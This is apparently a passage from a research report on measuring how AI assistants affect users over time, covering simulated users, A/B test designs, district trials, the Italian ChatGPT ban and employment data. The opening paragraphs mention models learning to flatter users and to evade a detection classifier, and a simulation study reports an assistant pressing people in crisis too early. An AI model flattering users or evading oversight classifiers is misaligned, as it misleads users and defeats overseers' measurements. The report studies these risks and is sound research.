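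Some proxies would be harmful targets from the start. People give a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential than to others, so optimising for approval could produce more such conversations. Huang and colleagues warn that models trained on people's preferences can learn to flatter users and claim a special understanding of them.

Companies can partly protect a proxy by keeping it out of training and withholding some of the test. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept 229 longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest rates on both sets, so they had probably not just learned the public test. Similarly, a company could use a withheld classifier to detect whether an assistant had learned to evade the original one. But a withheld classifier can't show whether handing over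 decisions still predicts loneliness. To check that, the company has to keep following some users and compare their later answers with its predictions.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also simulate users. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) did this to study how an assistant with a memory treats someone in the weeks after a mental health crisis, without putting anyone at risk. They turned months of chat histories donated by 22 people into descriptions of each person's life and way of writing. One language model then played the user and another the assistant over 60 sessions. In two thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or severe anxiety, after 30 sessions.

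In 14,256 simulations, the assistant gave plainly bad advice in only about 2% of the sessions after a crisis. More often, it pressed users to take steps they weren't ready for. It did this in 7.4% of its advice in crisis conversations, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches. It also left out support that clinicians would expect, most commonly a follow-up question or a plan for what to do next. When users never mentioned the crisis again, it left out such support in 59% of sessions after suicidal thoughts and 83% after an anxiety crisis.

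Someone reading only single replies would probably have missed these failures, because whether advice comes too early depends on what the user said before. Simulation also lets researchers test different versions of an assistant on the same long history before anyone uses them. A company could run this test on every new version. If the assistant's responses to people who hand over decisions changed a lot, that would be a reason to recalibrate the proxy.

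The simulated users can't supply the later outcome, because Min and colleagues decided in advance how they would behave when they returned to the crisis. Half of these returns followed a script of recovery, and the rest followed scripts in which the user was stuck, wavered or only pretended to be fine. The researchers therefore set the share of users who recover themselves, and they warn against reading it as an estimate for real people. They measured neither well-being nor safety, and they consider simulation much better suited to testing what an AI system would do than what a person would do.

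Giving the simulated users more freedom would not solve this. Reviewers judged about 88% of simulated messages to be true to the person described, the same share as for messages the person actually wrote. This shows that a model can imitate how someone writes, but not that it can predict whether she would leave her partner after particular advice or how lonely she would be six months later. The large number of simulations doesn't help either, because the researchers produced all of them by varying the tone and health knowledge of the same 22 people. A company that estimated h from simulated loneliness scores would be measuring a language model's predictions about loneliness, and would still need real people's answers to check them.

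## Experiments on a live service without stable identifiers

A company can test a new version of its assistant with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users version A and others version B. The company doesn't need to recruit anyone, so the test includes people who would never join a trial. But each person has to stay with one version, and the company can't ensure that if it can't recognise returning users. The same person might get version A on their phone on Monday and version B on their laptop on Thursday.

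### One person with several identifiers

Coey and Bailey (2016) worked out what a test measures when this happens in *People and Cookies*. In an invented example, everyone uses a phone and a laptop, and a separate coin toss decides which version each device gets. Version B raises satisfaction by 0.10 points for people who have it on both devices and by 0.05 points for people who have it on one.

Half of the devices with version B belong to people who have B on both devices and gained 0.1 points. The other half belong to people who have A on their other device and gained 0.05, so the average gain across B devices is 0.075 points. Half of the devices with version A belong to people who have A on both and gained nothing, and the other half belong to people who gained 0.05 from B on their other device, so the average gain is 0.025. The company measures a difference of 0.05 points, half the true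 effect.

For the general case, let n be the number of identifiers each person has, and μ(j) the average outcome among people who have version B on j of them. Let X be the number of a person's other n − 1 identifiers that happen to have version B. Then

measured effect = Σ P(X = j) × [μ(j + 1) − μ(j)]

where the sum runs from j = 0 to n − 1, and P(X = j) is the probability that exactly j of the others have version B. The test therefore measures a weighted average of the effects of switching one more identifier to B. If every identifier adds the same amount, each adds 1/n of the total, and the true effect is n times the measured one.

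If the identifiers add different amounts, the result depends on what share of them the company assigns to B. For example, if a user's first device with version B adds 0.08 points and the second adds 0.02, the test measures 0.05 points when half of all devices get version B, 0.074 when a tenth do, and 0.026 when nine tenths do. A company that repeated the test with a different split might wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke. Coey and Bailey recommend an even split where possible. Multiplying the measured effect by n then gives the right answer even if each further identifier adds less than the one before, as long as the amounts fall by the same amount each time.

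Coey and Bailey prove that the test can't overstate a benefit if each additional identifier assigned to version B helps. But if version B is a more flattering assistant, it might please people who get it on one device and annoy those who get it on all their devices. Suppose each person has two devices, and getting version B on the first adds 0.05 points while getting it on the second subtracts 0.10. The true effect is then −0.05, but a test that gave version B to a tenth of devices would show a gain of 0.035.

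Researchers can rarely find out how many identifiers each person has, because a company that could match identifiers to people would have no need to run tests on identifiers. Coey and Bailey could do so at Facebook, whose advertising service Atlas placed cookies on other companies' websites. When a person was signed in to Facebook, the cookie also carried a scrambled form of their account number. In July 2015, 49% of the people in these data had a single cookie, and over a tenth had more than ten. The people with a single cookie had only about 15% of all the cookies, which implies an average of about 3.3 cookies per person.

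The researchers used these figures and the results of two real advertising campaigns to simulate tests on cookies and on people. The effect measured on cookies was only 30.4% of the effect measured on people, and tests on cookies needed two to three times as many people to detect it equally often. With 2.5 million people, 65% of tests on people would have detected one campaign's effect on spending, compared with 36% of tests on cookies. People with several cookies added so much noise that the tests would have been better without their data.

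Coey and Bailey (2016) warn in *Imperfect Treatment Assignments* that a test that identifies users by cookies may miss a real effect because of its design. They mainly worry that companies will miss improvements and keep what they have. If a new version of an assistant harms people slowly, the risk is that the company tests for the harm, finds nothing significant and releases it.

The threefold figure comes from advertising in 2015, and nobody has published a similar count for users of AI assistants. The simulation assumed that an advertisement affects people with many cookies as much as people with one, and that it doesn't change how many cookies they have. Some people never sign in to Facebook on some of their devices, so the real dilution was probably worse than in the simulation.

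### A new version at every session

A service that can't recognise returning devices at all has to assign a version at random in every session, so the test treats someone with 30 sessions as 30 different users. Suppose that getting version B in all 30 sessions lowers people's loneliness by 0.30 points, with each session contributing 0.01. Sessions with version A and sessions with version B come from the same people, who have had the same number of earlier B sessions on average, so the company measures a difference of only 0.01 points, one thirtieth of the cumulative effect. Detecting that difference takes 900 times as many observations as detecting the cumulative effect would.

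Multiplying the result by 30 is unlikely to recover the true effect, because the company doesn't know how many sessions each person had and some effects take days to appear. If version B leads people to stop calling their friends, they might become lonely the following week. By then they are as likely to be in a session with A as in one with B, so the measured effect on loneliness is zero.

According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft's advertising service once chose between an advertiser's original campaign and the experimental one at every search, so one person could see ads from both. Microsoft later added assignment by cookie, which it recommends for testing the content of ads, but it still recommends assignment by search for testing bidding methods.

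Randomly assigning a version at each session works well for measuring immediate effects, such as whether the assistant answered a question correctly. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) examines a related design that brings different users into the test each day. In tests longer than a day, this gives a more precise result than keeping one group of the same size throughout, but the paper recommends it only to experimenters who aren't looking for changes that develop as people get used to a version. Keeping the same users lets a company adjust for their earlier behaviour, as a trial can with linked answers. In the paper's example, adjusting for a week of earlier data made the fixed group the more precise design in tests of up to 11 days. A company without identifiers can't make this adjustment because it can't link users to their earlier behaviour.

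### The post-period and newly treated users

Suppose a company manages to keep people on version B for three months, and they then behave differently from people on version A. Part of the difference is the immediate effect, which is what version B does to anyone who uses it today. The rest is the learned effect, which is how three months of use have changed people's habits. Someone studying long-run effects mainly wants to measure the learned effect, but an ordinary A/B test doesn't separate it from the immediate one.

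*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) presents methods that Google developed for search advertising, and their *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* explains the designs. Learned effects are often much smaller than immediate ones, and the immediate effect varies with the season and other changes to the service. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this variation with statistical models, so they changed the experiment instead.

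The invented figures below show how the designs would work for an assistant whose version B offers to make decisions for people.

| Version in the past three months | Version today | Sessions in which users hand over a decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10% |
| A | B | 14% |
| B | A | 13% |
| B | B | 17% |

In an ordinary test, users hand over a decision in 17% of sessions with version B and 10% with version A. Of the 7-point difference, 4 points are immediate and 3 are learned. With a post-period, the company ends the test after three months and gives everyone version A. Former version B users then hand over a decision in 13% of sessions, compared with 10% among the rest. Because both groups now have the same version, the 3-point difference must come from the versions they had before. Google also gives both groups the same version before a test, to check that they were alike at the start.

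A post-period gives no result until the test ends, which may take months. People may also begin to lose their new habits once version B is gone, so the company should measure soon after the switch. Google therefore added a second experiment that gives results during the test. Every day it draws a new random group from a large pool of people who nearly always have version A, and gives them version B for that day only. In the table, this compares the 17% for people who have had version B for three months with the 14% for people who have it only today. The difference is again 3 points, and the company can track it daily as it grows.

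Hohnhold and colleagues used these designs to study what they call ads blindness and sightedness, meaning that people become less or more inclined to click on search ads. They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves roughly fitted

learned effect at time t = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

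with about the same rate k for all ten changes. If k is known, a company can estimate the final effect before people reach it. If half of the effect appears in the first month, for instance, seven eighths will have appeared after three. The 3 points in the table would then imply a final effect of about 3.4.

People clicked on ads more after seeing relevant ads that led to good pages, and less after seeing poor ones. Google used these results to build a model that predicts learned effects from short-term measures of ad quality. The model is based on few cases because each required an experiment of about three months. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It later cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, although a short test might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money.

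Google still cites the 2015 study. In October 2023, a witness in the US government's case against the company was asked why it doesn't show more ads. He replied that the study had found that more ads drive users away, according to the transcript in The Capitol Forum's *102623 USA v Google PM* (2023). But a company that can measure a slow harm may still decide to accept it. The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020) reports that in 2015 Google decided to test a fourth ad at the top of its search results. People familiar with the discussions told reporters that some employees had objected, and one said that the company was under pressure to meet Wall Street's growth expectations.

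These designs are promising for AI assistants because the same comparison works for any behaviour that a classifier can detect, such as handing over decisions or asking for reassurance. However, they only measure habits within the service, and Google's experiments lasted months rather than years.

### Lost identifiers and departed users

Both of Google's designs need a group of people who keep the same version for months. Stable accounts make this easy. Facebook's testing system keeps a holdout group that sees none of the changes the company is testing, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used such a group for an experiment that had run for nine years. Google's search experiments relied on cookies, which many people lose much sooner.

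Integral Ad Science, which measures online advertising, found that about 40% of cookies last less than a day, mostly because people browse in private windows, and about 45% last more than a month. Taboola's *Where did my cookies go*, which excludes cookies that last less than a day, found that almost three quarters of cookies set by a site the person had visited directly were still there after 30 days. These figures come from advertising companies and describe websites in general, so they are only a rough guide to the users of an assistant.

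People who lose their cookies look like new users when they return, and the company may assign them to the other version. The people who remain in the test are those who don't clear their browsers or use private windows. If the test admits no new users, the remaining users become less typical of the whole population the longer it runs, as Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains.

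*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem and survivorship bias, which arises when researchers compare only people who still use the service. In one of its examples, a search engine gives worse results. People search more at first because they don't find what they want, so the search engine's share of all searches rises. But more of them abandon it, which hurts the company in the long run. An assistant that gives vague advice might likewise get more follow-up questions for a while.

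In a hypothetical test, 1,000 people have each version. In both groups, 500 people rate their satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10 and 500 rate it at 4, so the average is 6. Version B changes nobody's satisfaction, but it annoys 250 of the unhappy people into leaving. The average among the remaining 750 is 6.7, so version B appears to have made people happier. Georgiev notes in *What does "Learning Effect" mean?* that an apparent learned effect may likewise be a change in who is left.

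For some outcomes, a company can avoid this by counting everyone it originally assigned. For example, it can divide each group's total sessions by 1,000, which counts people who left as having none. It can't do the same for satisfaction, because people who have left don't answer questions.

People have asked Hohnhold and colleagues whether their learned effects might just reflect something odd about cookies that survive for months. They reply that ad quality predicted the effects, and that there is no obvious reason for ad quality to predict an error in the cookies. This is a good answer to the concern about people who routinely clear their browsers, but a weaker one to the concern about people who leave, because poor ads could drive them away. Those people would presumably have been the least willing to click, though, so their departure would have made ads blindness look smaller than it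 was.

### A stored label in place of an identifier

A company can run such an experiment without a cookie that identifies the device. In a hypothetical design, the software randomly chooses version A or B of the assistant at the first session, with equal probability, and stores that letter on the device. The device uses the same version from then on, and each session reports only the letter. Because half of all users share each letter, it doesn't reveal which sessions came from the same person.

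After six months, the company gives everyone version A and asks a random sample of users at the end of a session how satisfied they are with their lives. It then compares the answers across device labels. Suppose that six months with version B raised satisfaction by 0.10 points. If every device still has its label, the company will measure a difference of 0.10 points.

Now suppose that only a share r of the labels survives until the survey, and that the software draws a new label at random for everyone else. The people with new labels are a mixture of former A and B users, and the mixture is the same under either letter. With r = 0.6, the average gain among people labelled B is

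0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

and among people labelled A it is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02

The company measures a difference of 0.06 points. In general,

measured effect = r × true effect

so the company can divide its result by r to recover the true effect. This also magnifies the error due to chance, and the company needs 1/r², or about 2.8, times as many answers to be as precise as it would be with every label intact.

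The formula assumes that people lose their labels after the six months and before the survey. If they instead lose them at a steady rate during the six months, someone with a new label has spent some time using the version on that label. The measured effect is then about 0.08 points, provided that every month with version B contributes equally. If the software randomly assigns a version at every session, no label carries over to the next session, and the comparison measures only the last session's contribution.

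The company can't observe r directly, because someone who has lost a label looks like a new user. It could store the month in which the software drew each label and ask people whether they had used the assistant before that month. If the test began in March, the share of earlier users whose label still dates from March or before estimates r. The company can also compare only the people whose labels go back to the start of the test. Their answers show the full difference of 0.10 points without correction, and the company needs only about 1.7 times as many users as it would with every label intact. Adding the month makes each group smaller, but thousands of people would still share each label on a popular service.

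Neither method reveals the effect on people who lose their labels. Suppose version B raises satisfaction by 0.05 points among the 60% who keep their labels and by 0.20 among the 40% who don't. The true average effect is 0.11, but the company measures 0.03, divides by 0.6 and reports 0.05. This difference between the groups is plausible, because people who clear their browsers may be the ones who discuss the most private problems.

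Using several devices dilutes the measured effect further. If everyone divides their sessions equally between a phone and a laptop with separate labels, and 60% of labels survive, an effect of 0.10 appears as 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.03. Someone who always opens a private window gets a new label every time. The company could keep her on one version only by assigning that version to a whole group she belongs to, such as everyone in her district.

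The design can also use Google's method of comparing long-treated users with newly treated ones. The company would give a few randomly chosen devices labelled A version B for a single session, and compare these sessions with sessions on devices labelled B. Everyone compared would then be using version B, and their labels would show which version most of them had before. The company could follow a learned effect as it develops without identifying anyone.

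### Outcomes outside the service

These experiments directly measure only what people do in the company's own product. A short questionnaire at the end of a session can cover some outcomes outside the product, such as divorce or job loss, and the company needs to attach only the label to the answers. But people who have left the service never see the questionnaire.

People might stop using an assistant because its advice was useless, because it frightened them, or because they have sorted out their lives and no longer need it. A measure based on use would count all three as failures. If the share of sessions labelled B falls from 50% to 45% over six months, the company knows that the versions differ in some way, but not whether people left, came less often or cleared their browsers.

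The departures can leave even the direction of an effect uncertain. Suppose 1,000 people have each version, 200 leave under version A and 300 under version B, and 70% of those who remain in each group say their lives have improved. That is 560 people under A and 490 under B. Assume that 200 people would have left under either version and did equally well under both. The company's data would not show why the other 100 people left version B. If they left because it had solved their problems, B improved the lives of 30 more people than A. If it helped none of them, B improved the lives of 70 fewer.

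## Outcomes measured for whole populations

National surveys and statistics on employment and divorce still cover people who have stopped using an assistant. If the woman who asked about leaving her partner is married and gets divorced, the divorce statistics will include her whether she used an account, a private window or a model on her own laptop. Those statistics don't record that she asked an assistant, so researchers compare places, groups or dates that differ in access to assistants, which they can do without seeing any conversations.

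### Dilution

Most people in such a comparison are not affected by the assistant being studied. If a share p of the population is exposed to it, and exposure changes their outcome by an average of d standard deviations, the population average changes by p × d standard deviations. For example, if 10% are exposed and their outcome changes by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, the population average changes by 0.01 standard deviations.

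To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 15.7 / δ²

people in each group. The 1.96 is the multiplier from the 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance. A difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group. A difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000, because a tenfold smaller difference needs a hundred times as many people. This dilution comes from people who were never exposed, so it occurs even if every user has a single, permanent identifier.

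Researchers could use a much smaller sample if they compared only people who use the assistant, but they would need to know who in the places without access would have used it. They can still reduce the sample somewhat by choosing groups in which use is common. If half of all students use the assistant, the same effect on users moves the student average by 0.05 standard deviations, and about 6,300 students in each comparison group are enough.

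Population averages are nearly useless for detecting rare, severe harms. Suppose that 10% of adults use an assistant, and that using it causes a crisis in 1 in 10,000 of them that lowers their well-being by 3 standard deviations. The population average would fall by 0.00003 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 17 billion people per group, roughly twice the world's population.

It is better to count the crises. In a country with 50 million adults, these figures imply 500 extra cases. If hospitals normally admit 30,000 people a year for the same kind of crisis, chance alone typically shifts the total by about √30,000, or 173, so 500 more would stand out. But a rise of 1.7% could also come from a new ward, a change in how doctors diagnose patients or a hard winter, and even a complete national count provides no comparison group to rule these out.

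### Assigning whole districts at random

The best comparison comes from cluster randomisation, in which researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as districts or schools, instead of individuals. A company could give everyone in 20 of 40 districts a new version of its assistant, using only the approximate location of each connection to decide which version to provide. A person who switches from phone to laptop at home would still get the same version. A survey organisation would then interview a new random sample of residents in every district each year.

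A fresh sample has no attrition, and it includes people who tried the assistant and gave it up. Some people will still refuse to be interviewed. If many residents move between districts, a change in who lives there can look like an effect of the assistant. Researchers also can't use each person's earlier answer to make the result more precise.

The larger cost in precision comes from the districts. People in one district share employers, schools and weather, so their answers resemble each other, and 500 interviews there tell researchers less than 500 interviews spread over the country. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between districts. With m interviews per district, researchers need

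design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many people as they would if they had assigned individuals. With m = 500 and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. The 500 interviews are then worth about 83 independent ones. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 9,400 people per group instead of 1,570, or 19 districts on each side. Detecting the diluted effect of 0.01 would take about 940,000 people in nearly 1,900 districts on each side, more districts than many countries have.

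Interviewing more people in the same districts adds little precision. However many residents answer, a district provides no more information than 1/ρ independent people would, which is 100 here. With ten districts in each group, researchers can detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations with 500 interviews per district, and about 0.13 with 5,000. They gain more precision by adding districts, or by surveying every district before the trial and adjusting for its baseline results. If the adjustment reduced ρ to 0.002, the design effect with 500 interviews per district would fall from 6 to 2.

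Public health researchers have run trials like this for decades. In the Community Intervention Trial for Smoking Cessation (COMMIT), they matched 22 towns and cities in the United States and Canada in 11 pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for a four-year anti-smoking campaign. They followed a group of smokers by telephone and surveyed fresh samples of residents before and after the campaign. In results published in 1995, 30.6% of the light and moderate smokers they followed had quit in the campaign communities, compared with 27.5% in the others. Heavy smokers quit at about the same rate in both groups. In the fresh samples, the share of adults who smoked fell by 3.5 percentage points with the campaign and 3.2 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

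The two results are compatible. If light and moderate smokers made up about 15% of adults, an extra 3 in 100 of them quitting would lower the smoking rate by about half a point, which would be hard to detect with 11 pairs of communities. Smoking was also falling everywhere, including in the comparison communities. A trial of an AI assistant would face the same difficulty, because people in the districts without the new version could use a competitor's product.

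Assigning whole districts, unlike assigning individuals, makes it possible to include effects on people who don't use the assistant. Suppose an assistant helps applicants write better letters, and 20 of them get jobs that would otherwise have gone to their neighbours. If a trial compared users with non-users in the same district, the estimated gain would be at least 20 jobs, whereas the district's employment rate would correctly show no change.

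### Bans, outages and staggered releases

No company has published a trial of this kind for an AI assistant, as far as the research literature shows, so researchers look for events that changed access for other reasons. The best known began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned about four weeks later. Researchers usually study such events with a difference-in-differences design:

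effect = (change in Italy) − (change in comparison countries)

If programmers' activity fell by 8% in Italy and by 3% elsewhere because Easter was approaching, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 5 percentage points. The method assumes that without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed as much as it did in the other countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, applied it to more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the four working days from Monday 3 April and the same weekdays a week earlier. On an average day, 23% of users produced something. The ban raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from about −0.9 to 2.1, so it had no clear effect overall. Among people with newer accounts,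 output rose slightly, and project owners accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily check.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, and programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Less experienced programmers lost the most output.

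The studies used different comparison countries, and one recorded whether a person produced anything on a given day while the other counted how much. Bonabi and colleagues think the results differ mainly because programming moves through cycles of design, testing and feedback that four days can't cover. The short study's results also depended on what it measured. In an earlier version, since replaced, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on about 8,000 users and reported that the number of Italian users releasing finished software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They found this only among people who listed an employer or other organisation.

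Neither study is as precise as its number of users suggests, because the ban affected only one country. Anything else that happened to Italian programmers that April would count as an effect of the ban. With 20,000 Italian users and an intraclass correlation of only 0.001, the design effect would be 21 and the true margin of error 4.6 times as wide as if users were independent. Kreitmeir and Raschky's standard errors allow for similarity between one user's days but not between users in one country. They partly addressed this by repeating their analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022. They found almost no effect on either date, which makes it less likely that their result came from something else particular to Italy.

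The ban also left many people with access to AI assistants. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, still worked, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians searched much more for VPNs, which can disguise a user's country. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether such workarounds had distorted their results and concluded that this was unlikely. Washington University in St. Louis (2023) describes a third approach, in which researchers compared the share prices of Italian firms in different industries during the ban. Share prices can react within days to consequences expected years later, but they measure investors' beliefs about those consequences.

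Even a perfect study of a four-week ban would reveal little about long-run effects because, like the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI, it shows only what happens when established users stop. For example, an assistant might make a programmer 25% faster on any day she uses it, but leave her 10% slower on her own after two years of relying on it. With the assistant, she now works at 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times her original speed, a long-run gain of 12.5%. If she loses access, her speed drops to 0.9, and an analyst comparing the two speeds would conclude that the assistant makes her 25% faster, twice the true long-run gain. If her own speed had fallen by a quarter, she would be 6% slower with the assistant than if she had never used one, but the analyst would still measure a gain of 25%.

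In April 2023, ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so there was little long-run effect to find. Also, someone who can't ask ChatGPT about her marriage this week may ask next month instead, leaving the divorce statistics unchanged.

Service outages have this problem in a stronger form, because they last only hours. But they happen often, so researchers can average over many of them, and they suit outcomes that respond immediately. If calls to crisis lines rose whenever a popular assistant failed, that would be good evidence that some people in distress use it instead of calling. Researchers would have to compare each outage with the same hour on other days. They would also have to be careful with outages caused by heavy demand, since the event that increased demand might also have led more people to call crisis lines.

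Staggered releases offer longer comparisons. When a company launches a feature in one country a year before another, researchers can compare the two for that year. The early country may differ in relevant ways, for instance because the company chose it for its enthusiastic users or lenient regulator. Once the second country has the feature, continuing to use the first as a comparison can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose that access improves well-being by 0.1 standard deviations after one year and 0.3 after two. In the second year, the late country gains 0.1 while the early one gains another 0.2. The difference in differences is −0.1, although access improved well-being in both countries. Bonabi and colleagues preferred to study a sudden ban partly because gradual adoption creates errors of this kind.

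### Depressive symptoms among American adults

Without any such event, researchers can ask a cross-section of the population about AI use and well-being. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in all 50 states in April and May 2025. Participants completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27, where 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. About 10.3% said they used AI daily, and 32% of these scored 10 or more, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar traits, daily users had 29% higher odds of reaching that score (95% interval 15% to 46%).

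The researchers state that the results fit AI use causing depression, depression leading people to use AI, or neither. The first explanation is less convincing because there was no sign that more use within a day went with more symptoms. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Personal use was associated with depressive symptoms but use for work or school was not, which fits either direction of causation. Adjusting for social media use didn't change the association, which suggests that it doesn't simply reflect time spent online.

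The same team then tried to establish the order of events in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). They analysed repeated surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 as if people had been assigned to frequent or infrequent use, and weighted the answers to make the two groups comparable. Depressive symptoms changed by 0.18 points less among people who used AI several times a week than among the others (interval −0.94 to 0.59). Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most American adults.

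That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Only 3,109 of 19,099 people (16.3%) returned for the follow-up, and, as in the four-week ChatGPT trial, the starting level may already have included part of the effect. Still, the result suggests that at least part of the gap in the larger survey existed before people took up AI.

This gap would not have shown up in a national average. If daily use raises scores by about 1 point and less frequent use has no effect, then with 10.3% of adults using AI daily, the national average rises by 0.1 points. The standard deviation is 6.7, so the change is 0.015 standard deviations, and detecting it between two otherwise identical countries would take about 70,000 people in each. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found almost no association between how often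 students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Using it to search for information was associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and using it for writing help or companionship was associated with slightly more.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment records can be studied without asking people anything. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The records don't show whether any of these people used AI, so they ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment of young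 workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. This is consistent with a 19% shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations, because those workers are a small share of the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations at the start, so the shortfall comes to at most about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

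Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's published index of the occupational tasks that people bring to Claude, which is based on conversation records not linked to the workers. The index separates conversations in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude commonly did the task, but not consistently in those where it commonly helped. Researchers can therefore use unlinked records to measure exposure and take outcomes from another source.

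Other economists attribute the gap mainly to remote work, which may make it harder to supervise and train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77). In separate analyses, being two standard deviations higher on either measure predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in an occupation's share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both measures together, the association with remote work remained, but the one with AI shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero.

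Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask with a similar result for pay. New workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but not consistently less in those exposed to AI. Another objection is that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, as Forked Lightning points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article on Lambert and Schindler's paper.

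Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own analysis. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They also found slower growth in exposed occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They accept that exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and then declined. But by November 2022 those occupations were back at roughly their earlier level relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years after that.

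Part of the disagreement may come from the data, since one team used payrolls and the other used online career profiles and advertisements. Data on millions of workers also don't help much to separate the effects of AI and remote work, because exposure to each varies only between occupations, and the payroll analysis had about 600 occupations. Because the two exposures have a correlation of 0.77, the margin of error for each effect is about 1.6 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. When two causes are correlated, an analysis also tends to attribute some of the effect of the less accurately measured one to the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly poor to explain their result. Remote work may also have contributed to AI's effect. If working from home led companies to put junior tasks into writing, and this made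 the tasks easier to automate, then adjusting for remote work would remove some of AI's effect.

Two other checks weaken the finding more than remote work does. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap from 18 to 9 points, although this may also remove part of AI's effect, since models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. The gap is also much smaller in a large US Census Bureau survey, where it was 2 points between 2022 and 2024, with an interval that included zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but not for education, health and government. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as an estimate of what AI caused. The payroll data are strong evidence that beginners in many office jobs have had a bad few years, but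 much weaker evidence of how far AI is responsible.

The records also don't track the same people over time. Almost everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was too young to be in that group in November 2022, and the gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more. The people affected never got a job, and some may never have used an AI assistant. Conversation records could not have shown this, even if an AI company had linked all of each user's sessions.

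### From group averages to individual users

The payroll results compare groups, so they don't show whether young people who use AI are more likely to lose out on jobs. In exposed occupations, the applicants who use AI might be the ones who get hired. Assuming that a pattern between groups also holds between the individuals in them is called the ecological fallacy.

In an invented example, two districts have the same number of adults. Eastfield is a suburb full of families, and Westport is a city centre where many people live alone.

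| | Share who use an assistant | Lonely users | Lonely non-users | Lonely adults overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastfield | 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Westport | 60% | 25% | 35% | 29% |

In both districts, users are 10 points less likely to be lonely than non-users. An analyst who has only the first and last columns would conclude that they are 27.5 points more likely to be lonely, by seeing that use is 40 points higher in Westport and loneliness 11 points higher, then extrapolating from a district with no users to one with only users. Loneliness is higher in Westport because more people there live alone, and people who live alone are lonelier whether or not they use an assistant and perhaps also keener to try one.

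Researchers can avoid the fallacy by asking each person about both use and loneliness, as Perlis and colleagues did for depression. They can then see how users and non-users differ, but again can't tell whether the use or the loneliness came first. Researchers could also ask both questions in randomly assigned districts, which would give them a sound comparison between districts.

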